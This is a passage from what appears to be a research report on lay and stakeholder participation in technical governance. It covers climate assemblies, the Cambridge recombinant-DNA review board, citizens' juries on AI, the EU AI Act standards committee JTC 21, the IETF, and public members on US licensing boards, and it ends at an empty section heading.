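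The French process ended with a flawed vote. The steering committee announced the rules late and had members vote on blocks of measures. Nearly 90% supported a block of three advertising measures, but nobody knows how popular each one was.

Assembly members' control over drafting did not extend to policy. According to research that Demski and colleagues cite, France has adopted about 20% of the measures in full and 51% in part or in modified form, and has dropped or not yet acted on 22%. The British government never formally responded to its assembly.

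### How much members learn

In the earlier example of a mixed panel, adding four lay members to five experts stopped lowering accuracy once each lay member was right about 66% of the time. Nobody has measured whether an assembly can bring people to that level. *Assessing the effectiveness of climate assemblies* (2025) found that evaluations are mostly improvised and focus on participants' satisfaction. Irish members, for instance, rated the information they received as understandable, balanced and of high quality. Those ratings are encouraging, but a member who is new to a subject would find it hard to notice what a briefing left out.

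Studies find that members understand the issues better afterwards and that their opinions change. The best evidence of opinion change comes from studies with a comparison group. In a 2019 experiment called America in One Room, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend of briefings and discussion. A control group answered the same questions without attending. The participants' views on policy became considerably less polarised. The experiment shows that such a weekend can change people's opinions, but not that the new opinions were more accurate.

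The evidence is also mixed on whether information or discussion does more to change people's minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a 12-member Australian jury on a rainforest road and found that most of the change came while jurors were absorbing information, before they formally began to deliberate. In an Irish quasi-experiment, O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter found that discussion mattered more. If information matters more, whoever writes the briefing has more influence than whoever runs the discussion.

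A better test would randomly assign similar people to three groups. The first would receive a briefing and deliberate, the second would receive only the briefing, and the third would receive neither. All three would then answer factual questions that the briefing had not directly covered, which would show whether members had learned to judge evidence or had only memorized it.

### Learning or following?

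Irish members could propose their own policies, and one raised seaweed as an alternative to animal protein. But all 13 of their recommendations reflected the experts' proposals, of which there were about 60. The setting may have encouraged this, because witnesses spoke from a raised platform while members sat at round tables and mostly asked for clarification. One member later recalled asking the experts what the assembly should recommend, because the members were complete novices.

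In *Climate Change Communication and Public Engagement in Interpersonal Deliberative Settings*, Muradova, Walker and Colli studied which proposals the Irish members adopted. According to Demski and colleagues' summary, it mattered how effectively the speakers communicated and how often they mentioned a proposal. Repetition is a bad reason to believe something, though several experts may repeat an idea because the evidence for it is strong.

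Members did use their own judgement in choosing 13 ideas from about 60. Recommending a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming took some courage in a country with a powerful farm lobby. Every recommendation won at least 80% of the vote. The prime minister rejected the tax as soon as the report came out, and a parliamentary committee later endorsed most of the other recommendations but not the tax. Residents chosen by lot have no donors or voters to please, which may make them harder for an industry to influence than elected politicians are.

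Experts had even more control over the options in a 2021 Dutch online questionnaire, in which 10,810 people advised the government on how to cut emissions by 55%. Researchers and officials had selected ten policies, and participants could see how close their chosen mix came to the target. The website presented the expected effects as settled facts, and participants had no expert to question. In a sample of 2,000 comments, the most frequent complaint was that there were too few options. Participants could suggest others, and their ideas included legal rights for nature, a radical proposal, but the researchers left these suggestions out of their main conclusions.

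The Dutch participants had more influence on questions of value. The researchers used participants' comments to identify four conditions for public support, including that polluters should pay and that policy should protect people on low incomes. Interviews suggest that policymakers had not fully appreciated these conditions, and the climate minister promised parliament to consider them.

Whether following an expert harms an assembly's judgment depends on what members could have worked out without one. Suppose 99 members vote on a factual question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If 20 members adopt the opinion of an impressive witness who is right 80% of the time, the assembly's accuracy falls to about 86%. With 40 followers it falls to 80%, because the assembly is right only when the witness is. But if members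 would otherwise be guessing, 20 followers raise its accuracy from 50% to about 79%. Real members all hear the same evidence, so they are never fully independent and the 98% is far too optimistic. The example still shows why deference can be sensible on a technical question that members cannot judge, but harmful when they have relevant knowledge of their own.

Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* and concluded that experts influence assemblies, but not always improperly. Improper influence can come from how experts frame an issue, members' deference to authority, experts' greater knowledge, control of the agenda, and facilitators who pass on expert views. The risk is higher when time is short, the subject is very technical, or the organisers choose experts secretly or from a narrow range.

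In the same review, assembly members reinterpreted expert advice and reached independent judgements when they had plenty of time, heard experts who disagreed, had their own role protected and worked with neutral facilitators. An assembly can arrange all of these conditions. But if the specialists share a mistake, the organisers will have to look for dissenting witnesses in another field or among the people who use the technology.

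### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 a panel of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to judge a technical risk. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In 1975 about 150 scientists, almost all of them specialists, had met at Asilomar in California and agreed on provisional safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976. Harvard and MIT wanted to do the research in Cambridge, but the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, strongly opposed it.

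The city council used its public health powers to ban the work for three months and create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, as Scheffler recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had decided against filling the board with a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because scientists were divided over the hazards, few of those who understood the subject had an open mind, and some had an interest in the research.

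Sullivan told a press conference that he had picked nine "laymen", The Harvard Crimson reported. They included a former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer and a nun who worked for a hospital board. But the city's health commissioner chaired the board, and other members were an infectious-disease doctor, a public health nurse and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science. No member was listed as a molecular biologist. By this report's definitions, the board was partly lay and partly multidisciplinary, so its success cannot be credited to lay judgement alone.

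The board had unusual powers for a citizens' panel. With the city manager's approval, it could hire its own scientific consultants, and it could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. Sullivan gave it two months, but according to *A Controversy On Tape*, members spent five months cross-examining experts on both sides.

The board recommended allowing the research in laboratories at the second-highest of four safety levels, under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. It took these rules from the reports of other groups that had studied the question. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge's regulations went beyond the federal ones by requiring safety training and giving laboratory technicians a place on the oversight committees. Technicians would be among the first people exposed in an accident, and they know which procedures their colleagues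 skip.

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that it had "exercised sober judgement". In early 1977 Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban on the research failed, and the council, including Vellucci, then voted unanimously to adopt the board's recommendations (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

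The board was right to let the work go ahead, though its extra precautions were probably stricter than the risk required. Scientists soon concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous, and the NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978. The board's precautions don't seem to have driven the industry away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call the ordinance the most restrictive in the country and argue that it unexpectedly created good conditions for business. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* explains that clear rules gave companies and their lenders enough certainty to invest in laboratories. The city extended the rules to private firms in 1981, and the Boston area became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. The area also had Harvard and MIT, so the rules may have done little for the industry beyond not obstructing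 it.

The board met most of Newig's conditions. It had months to spend on one question, and prominent scientists who disagreed with each other worked nearby. It could start from federal guidelines that specialists had written. Checking and amending a draft is much easier than writing one, and it may be the most that a mainly lay panel should attempt on a technical subject. The board is a single success that people still remember, so it is weak evidence of how such panels usually perform.

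### Citizens' juries on AI

A citizens' jury is a smaller version of an assembly. Most juries on AI have considered how people should use it, which is largely a question of values. In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues reported on two English juries of 18 members each that weighed the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain their decisions. Jurors preferred accuracy in health care, but in recruitment and criminal justice they gave explanations at least as much weight. Other juries have discussed facial recognition and other biometric technology, or the sharing of medical data.

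The Brussels jury that lost more than half its members considered an imaginary system that would ration electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) report in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* that the jury met for three eight-hour sessions and spent about a third of that time learning. The expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers had thought of inviting people from local energy-sharing groups but did not, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their assumptions about who counted as an expert.

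The jurors decided which households should get power first and wrote seven principles, including that the system should meet everyone's basic needs and favour disadvantaged people. Some principles concerned safety, such as a rule that the system must not cut off a household without checking the situation there. Jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would reach decisions, but nobody could tell them because the system did not exist.

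The organisers had also told facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all. One juror complained in a questionnaire that this omission was the main bias in the process. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to run the jury, largely accept the criticism, explaining that their project's focus on AI had narrowed the question. They admit that the principles resemble the abstract lists that expert committees produce. A jury that cannot reject a technology can still improve the conditions for its use, but the developer should not cite the jury's report as public approval.

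### AI tools that explain the evidence

AI could make some of an assembly's learning easier. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney et al., 2026) suggests using it to turn long briefing papers into audio or video, and to reduce members' questions to a number that an expert can answer. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a 40-member assembly deliberated in seven languages, and each member received a daily summary in their own language, checked by a facilitator. AI might also point out an objection that the group has ignored, which would help counter groups' tendency to overlook what only one member knows.

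A tool used in Japan addresses the same problem by having each member answer on-screen questions, after an expert has spoken, about what they think and what they still do not understand. The answers appear on a larger screen at their table before the discussion starts, so a quiet member's doubt is already visible when the most confident person begins to talk.

The same tools can steer people. Shutaro Aoyama, one of the Japanese tool's developers, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries can affect what members think. He calls the worst outcome "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which a member reads a fluent statement of a position, recognises parts of it and accepts the rest. This would repeat the problem with the British slides, except that nobody could trace the wording to a particular expert.

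Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes two other dangers. Summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may fold them into a general category or omit them. And if a system adapts its explanations to each member's education and background, people at the same table may work from different facts. Simpler explanations usually leave something out, and members with less education would not see what was omitted.

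Members may also learn less if they rely on AI to do their thinking. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that leave people more capable after they stop using them from those that leave them less capable. They cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they no longer had it. Few tools made for assemblies have been tested this way, and Chwalisz and colleagues say they mostly have to reason about the likely effects. An organiser could get some idea of what members have learned by asking them to explain the main evidence to one another, without the tool, before they vote.

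Using these tools to discuss AI creates a conflict of interest. A few private companies control much of the technology, as Weinberg notes, and public bodies often lack the staff to check it. If an assembly were judging an AI company's safety record, the company's own model might summarise the evidence against it. Organisers could have models from two rival developers summarise the same documents and have a person write a third version. Members could then ask witnesses about the differences, although an error that both models made would be harder to notice.

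## Who takes part in writing technical standards

Unlike a citizens' assembly, a European standards committee is open to almost anyone with an interest in the subject, but its members must supply their own time, money and knowledge of procedure. Companies can usually do this more easily than charities, universities or trade unions.

The best-documented case in AI is the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. These standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, so the case is only indirectly relevant to frontier AI.

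### From request to legal effect

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but it leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions.

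The Commission first sends a request to one or more of three private standards organisations. In May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Experts join it through their national body and draft the text in working groups, which proceed by consensus. Consensus here means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a major point, so some members may still disagree.

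The draft then goes to public enquiry. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the working group decides which comments to accept. The usual comment form has fields for the clause at issue and replacement wording, so the group can easily set aside a general complaint that the draft neglects workers.

Next, the national bodies vote. Each decides its position in its own committee, called a mirror committee. If they approve the text, the Commission checks it against the Act and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the matching requirements of the Act. National governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

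Companies can try to show compliance without following the standard, but the European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that following it can be the only practical way. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

### Counting the members

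CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the members of their committee JTC 21. For *Bias baked in* (January 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other sites for people involved in the committee. It found 143 people, of whom 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. The campaign group also examined three of the national mirror committees.

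| Committee | Members counted | From industry | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | no figure | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| UK | 89 | more than half | about 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | no figure | no figure |

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership of JTC 21 at more than 200. The Commission conceded that industry had the majority but called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. If there were exactly 200 members, the 78 known to work for companies and consultancies would make up at least 39%. If all 57 members missing from the count also did, the share would be about 68%. The count therefore shows that industry has a large presence but does not prove that it has a majority.

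A year later, the Commission wrote that a March 2025 questionnaire had shown that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" supplied more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's result may differ partly because it grouped self-employed consultants with companies. People who care about balance may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform that only participants can use. The committee has also kept growing, and CEN-CENELEC now reports over 300 experts from more than 20 countries.

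### What participation costs

Membership figures are a poor guide to who writes the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. Whether the writers include anyone from outside industry matters more than the balance among the other members.

Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills, and national bodies may charge a membership fee. Members also need to learn the procedure. One person from a non-profit organisation said it took nine months just to get access to the documents, while some colleagues had been writing standards for twenty years. *Generative AI and international standardization* describes the same imbalance between participants from civil society, who often have to fit the work around another job, and full-time standards experts, who are better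 at using the procedures to advance their employers' aims.

Interviews with committee members support this account. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended meetings of JTC 21 and interviewed 16 of its experts. Their experiences varied by type of organisation, but they agreed that the system was hard to understand and short of people. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), adds that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, whereas academics and civil society experts struggle to find time and money. The interviews help explain why an open committee might still be unbalanced, although 16 are too few to show how common each experience is.

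In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also found that cost, time and obscure procedures kept civil society groups out of standards work, and doubted that JTC 21 had enough expertise in fundamental rights.

The consensus rule makes these costs matter more. Opposition counts only if somebody sustains it, and a volunteer who objects in March but cannot attend in May may find that the group has moved on, while a company with a team can send someone to every meeting.

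A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point, and said that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also reported seeing employees of one company support each other from different national delegations. A chair could therefore mistake one company's opinion for wide agreement among countries.

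Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation. The role gives them some choice over how to present a position and when to ask for clarification, but it does not give the company three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on.

The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that the committee needs people who understand the technology and that companies will be the main users of its work. Both points are sound. A developer is more likely than a trade union to know whether a proposed test is feasible, and a standard doesn't protect anyone if it can't be applied. But a committee can get this knowledge from a minority of its members. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a former participant, observes that companies also want the standard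 to resemble the procedures they already use. Such a standard would save them money whether or not those procedures are good.

### A dispute over the meaning of "risk"

The committee's best-known dispute began with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI, written by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committees, US technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use it for the part of the AI Act that requires a quality management system. Adopting it would have saved companies from following two standards.

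In the ISO standard, "risk" meant risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring system wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company using the first meaning could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the money the system saves. Under the second, it has to consider the harm to the applicants, whatever the savings. Defining "risk" therefore involves a value judgment about whose losses matter.

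JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody on the international one had challenged its definition of risk until the question arose in Europe. Members of the international committee, which companies dominated, seem to have made the same mistake, but wider membership may not have exposed it. Unlike the international committee, JTC 21 had to satisfy a law that protects people's rights.

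The case also shows the advantage of writing the first draft. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international texts, and six of those editors represented companies. The civil society organisations in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the international meetings. Adding them to a European committee does less good if the committee starts from a text written elsewhere, and the same problem could arise with the standards body that AI companies are planning.

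Some questions of value may never reach a vote because the committee avoids them. The Act requires providers to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level but does not define that level. Gornet argues that standards organisations avoid such choices by keeping their texts general, and so repeat the principles in older ethics charters. Since the Act lets most providers assess their own compliance, a vague standard leaves those providers to decide how much risk other people should bear.

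### Did the remedies change the text?

The EU has long funded four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standards work. The Commission reports that their average yearly grants, which cover all their work on standards, are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). If one expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to follow every European standard that affects workers. Other grants help individual experts from universities, small firms and civil society.

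The four organisations can speak in JTC 21 but have no vote, unlike members who hold reserved public seats on a licensing board. They still have some procedural power. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. ANEC has experts in every working group, but ECOS seems mostly to observe.

In January 2023, JTC 21 also created a task group on inclusiveness, at the suggestion of ETUC and Small Business Standards. An ETUC representative has led it from the start, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced that an ANEC representative had joined as co-chair. The task group organised the questionnaire on membership and helps to produce the newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. These measures make the committee's work easier to follow but don't give anyone the time to attend its meetings.

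The third remedy was closer involvement by the Commission. Seven officials are registered as observers. They attend meetings and explain what the Act requires, but they do not draft the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission will also use its own staff for the final assessment. For earlier standards it relied on Ernst & Young, a consultancy that advises technology companies and had people on JTC 21.

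There is little public evidence that the funded experts changed a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to the quality management standard "from the beginning" and pressing for clear requirements, but it identifies no clause that ANEC wrote or altered. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. The clearest substantive change is the rejection of the organisational meaning of risk. Experts on the committee objected to that meaning, and so did the Commission, which had more influence because it could refuse to recognise the finished standard.

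The funded experts may well have had more influence than this suggests. A good objection in a working group can change a sentence without leaving a public trace. Crippa and Bayer could study whose comments IPCC authors accepted because they had both the comments and the authors' responses. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents confidential, but researchers could do the same for JTC 21 if the two bodies released the comments on each draft, with the commenter's organisation and the group's decision.

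### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory made a formal complaint about this secrecy to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asking her to examine whether the Commission was ensuring an open and balanced process. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and make consultants name the clients they represented.

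The Commission replied that its expert groups have to exclude people with conflicts of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would remove the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise. This is a reasonable objection to banning interested members, but publishing their affiliations would exclude nobody. The committee's own platform lists each expert's affiliation only as the national body that appointed them, so members may not know who employs the other experts.

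The Commission also argued that the public's right to see harmonised standards does not extend to drafts and minutes, because a draft has no legal effect. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. DIN lists the draft quality management standard, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), from €149.80, although registered users can usually read DIN's drafts online for free. Whether or not the law requires access to drafts, people outside the committee can influence a text more easily before it takes effect.

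In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote that the Commission had clarified its efforts on inclusiveness but that important questions about transparency remained. The decision came on 25 November. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the inquiry found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to increase civil society's part in it. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures and suggested ways to do so. Because an inquiry into maladministration tests only how the Commission did its job, the finding does not show whether the standards are good or whether companies had too much influence over them.

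### Why the standards are late

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. CEN and CENELEC approved the first one, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026 and published it that summer. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The organisations expected the Commission to publish the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal later in 2026. Until then, following the standard gives a company no presumption of compliance.

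The EU postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). People assessed using those systems will therefore wait longer for the protection that the standards were meant to provide.

Disagreement among members explains some of the delay. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof. The dispute was mainly between supporters of the international text and experts who thought it did not fit the Act, so it is poor evidence that adding consumer and union representatives slowed the work.

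Other causes had little to do with membership. According to a 2024 CEN-CENELEC presentation, the committee had two years for work that normally takes three to five. The subject was new, and so was the task of writing product standards to protect fundamental rights. Gornet found that this task confused many of the technical specialists. The same standards have to suit systems as different as exam software and border checks, which makes precise requirements hard to write.

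In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experienced experts finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. A few people can agree on wording faster than a large committee, but this also gives members who can attend only occasionally less of a part in the drafting.

Yeung and Shaw propose instead that the Commission write the rules itself. The AI Act allows this through "common specifications", which would have much the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. The Commission is a public body that answers to Parliament and the courts, and citizens could read its rules for free. But companies lobby the Commission too, and its officials would need enough technical knowledge to draft rules as well as review them. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no current plans for common specifications, though it might reconsider if the finished standards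 proved inadequate.

### Open to individuals: the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, removes some of these barriers. It has no formal membership or national delegations. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free, and the group has to confirm its decisions there, so people who cannot travel can still object. Participants speak as individuals, although many do the work as part of their jobs.

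It also gives less weight to numbers when judging agreement. In a 2014 guide, Pete Resnick explains that a chair should ask whether the group has properly answered each objection, not how many people raised it. In his example, a hundred people who only repeat that they oppose a proposal need not stop it. This rule would deal with the seven colleagues under one line manager better than a show of hands does, but it relies on a chair who understands the technical arguments well enough to recognise a good answer.

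Employers still matter despite open access. In counts kept by Jari Arkko, a former IETF chair, the equipment maker Cisco has long been the largest single employer of IETF authors. The IETF guards against concentration in at least one place, the committee that selects its leaders, where no more than two of the ten voting members may have the same employer.

As companies became more active in the IETF between 1993 and 2003, the organization took longer and longer to agree on standards. In a 2012 paper, the economist Timothy Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from the standards. Simcoe used the share of mailing-list messages from commercial participants as a sign of how much money was at stake, and compared proposed standards with documents that would not become standards. The comparison makes it less likely that growing technical complexity explains the whole slowdown,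 because complexity should have delayed both kinds of document.

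## Whether public members prevent regulatory capture

Consumer groups and trade unions can join a standards committee if they can afford it, but committees don't reserve seats for them. Many US licensing boards do reserve seats for public members. These boards decide who may practise medicine, dentistry and many other occupations, and practitioners usually hold most of the seats. The share of public members varies between states and over time, so researchers can check whether boards with more public members are tougher on the profession.

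### What public members can and cannot fix

Public members of a medical board have no colleagues to protect or competitors to keep out, but like other lay members, they depend on insiders for information. A public member judging an operation that went wrong learns about it from the accused doctor, the expert witnesses and the doctors on the board. If they all call the result an acceptable complication, the public member has little basis for disagreeing.

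In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite favoured cooperation between regulators and companies but recognised that long, friendly dealings also make capture easier. They proposed bringing in a public interest group as a third party, with access to everything the regulator knows, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that wanted a corrupt bargain would then have to win over the group as well. If the company succeeded, a rival group could compete to take the first group's place.

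Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind an organised group with its own staff, so the group would be a stakeholder representative. A typical public member can read the files and vote, but has no staff and cannot go to court after losing the vote. Their proposal rests mainly on theory, and full access does little for a group that can't afford staff to read what it receives. The small grant that European trade unions get for standards work shows how easily that could happen.

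### Comparing medical boards with themselves

*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) provides the strongest statistical test, comparing each board with itself over time. Law and Hansen tested whether discipline changed more on boards whose characteristics had changed than on boards that had stayed the same, after allowing for national trends. A simple comparison between states would be misleading, because a state with more public members might also have worse doctors or more demanding patients.

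The data covered 65 boards in 1993, 1996, 1999 and 2003. The main measure was the number of penalties per 1,000 doctors, which averaged about seven a year. Penalties included lost licences, restricted licences and lesser sanctions such as reprimands.

When a board became independent of the rest of the state government, such as the health department, it imposed 1.66 more penalties per 1,000 doctors, or about 24% of the average. Independence here does not mean independence from doctors. Each additional staff member per 1,000 doctors was associated with 0.28 more penalties per 1,000 doctors, and each additional board member per 1,000 doctors with 1.14 more. The results for independence and staff were only weakly significant. Doctors with more freedom to regulate themselves therefore seem to have punished one another more often, contrary to a simple theory of capture.

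Law and Hansen found that the share of public members had no detectable effect on total penalties, or on lost and restricted licences taken separately, but their study could easily have missed a useful effect. If a 12-member board replaced one doctor with a public member, going from two public members to three, their estimate implies 0.4 more penalties per 1,000 doctors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 fewer (a 7% fall) to 1.3 more (a 19% rise).

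One reason for this uncertainty is that board membership changed little. Most boards had between 10% and 30% public members throughout the period, and none had a public majority, so the study provides no evidence about what a majority would do. Law and Hansen believe that boards usually need near-unanimity to act, and they infer that even a few outsiders could have real influence. But requiring near-unanimity mainly helps members who want to block a penalty, since a public member who wants a harsher penalty still has to persuade nearly all the doctors.

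Lillvis and McGrath (2016), in *Directing Discipline*, extended the data to 2006, included every year, and found that boards imposed fewer penalties as their share of public members grew. The table applies both studies' estimates to the same 12-member board.

| | Law and Hansen | Lillvis and McGrath |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1993, 1996, 1999, 2003 | Every year, 1993–2006 |
| Observations | 229 | 683 |
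| Average penalties per 1,000 doctors | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Effect of replacing one doctor with a public member | +0.4 | −1.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.5 to +1.3 | −2.3 to −0.2 |

The larger study contains less new information than its size suggests. Lillvis and McGrath filled in missing years of data on board characteristics with the last known figure, and only 38 of the 65 boards ever changed their share of public members. Boards that oversee very few doctors also produce extreme penalty rates, because one extra penalty among 100 doctors raises the rate by ten per 1,000. Utah's board for osteopathic physicians averaged 58 penalties per 1,000 doctors, compared with about five for California's main medical board. Lillvis and McGrath report consistent results from statistical methods designed for counts, which makes it less likely that these small boards explain the whole finding.

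An earlier study by Andrew Dolan and Nicole Urban found that between 1960 and 1977, boards with more non-physicians disciplined doctors more often. Law and Hansen suggest that public members may have mattered more then, because doctors faced little outside scrutiny. By the 1990s, lawsuits, insurers and the press were pushing every board to act. But Dolan and Urban did not compare each board with itself over time, so lasting differences between states could also explain their result.

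### Whether more discipline is better

None of these studies measures capture directly. In Lillvis and McGrath's data, Arizona's main medical board imposed 13.3 penalties per 1,000 doctors a year and Delaware's imposed 2.4. Delaware's rate might have been lower because its board ignored misconduct or because its doctors behaved better. Lillvis and McGrath argue that no level of discipline is clearly right, since excessive punishment can cause shortages of doctors and raise costs.

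Boards can also punish people for the wrong things. *Absence and Violation* (Grace, 2020), a study of Wisconsin's licensing boards, describes an engineer who was two hours short of the required training. The board fined the engineer $390 and ordered an ethics course. Someone who judged the board by its number of penalties would take this case as evidence of vigorous oversight.

Capture may instead appear in rules about who can work. North Carolina's dental board told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. Six of its eight members were dentists, one was a hygienist and one represented consumers. The consumer representative did not prevent the ban, but the Federal Trade Commission successfully challenged it. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that boards controlled by people active in the trade are not exempt from competition law unless the state actively supervises them.

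There is a little evidence that public members affect entry rules. A preliminary study by Andreas Broscheid, which the *Journal of Medical Regulation* described in *Public Members* (2002), covered medical boards from 1986 to 1993. Boards with public members were less likely to require applicants to interview, and Broscheid thought that public members preferred more objective tests of quality. But these boards also tended to have stricter educational requirements, which can keep out competitors too.

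A more informative measure is what a board does after establishing serious misconduct. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, read five years of decisions by Tennessee's medical board and found that it often let doctors keep practising after offences such as selling forged prescriptions or trading drugs for sex. British medical tribunals seemed harsher on major misconduct. These tribunals include lay members, but they are also separate from the body that sets standards for doctors and have written guidance on penalties. Any of these differences, or differences between the two health systems, could explain the result.

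### Empty seats

Reserving seats for public members cannot help prevent capture if the seats are empty. Grace found that 49 of the 84 seats that Wisconsin law reserved for public members were vacant in January 2020. The total counts some seats twice, because members of a specialised section also sit on its parent board, but the vacancy rate is about the same without the duplicates. Both public seats on the pharmacy board were vacant, as were all three on the cosmetology board.

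Grace also checked attendance at 36 meetings of some of the most active boards. Eight of the meetings had no public member present, including two held by a section that had no public members. Practitioners chaired all 33 boards and sections with power to make rules, and at least 12 of the chairs were active in a trade association. Grace worked for the Badger Institute, a think tank that favours less licensing, but the vacancy figures come from official membership lists.

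The way states find candidates may be part of the problem. In Wisconsin, trade associations often suggest practitioners to the governor's office, but few organisations have a similar interest in finding someone to represent the public on the cosmetology board. The work is also demanding. Public members of medical boards told the *Journal of Medical Regulation* that they spent 10 to 40 or more hours a month on it, usually alongside another job.

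Public members are often few. *The Role and Value of Public Members in Health Care Regulatory Governance* describes a 2016 survey in which they made up an average of 9% to 15% of national health care regulatory boards. State medical boards had more. A 2021 survey by Doug Wojcieszak, summarised by Patient Safety Learning, found that public members were at least a quarter of the voting members on nearly half of the state boards.

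More than half of the public members in Wojcieszak's survey had no measurable medical background or experience, including in patient safety. This is expected because states created these seats for people outside the profession, but it means many public members depend on their physician colleagues to explain the evidence.

### Testimony from the boards

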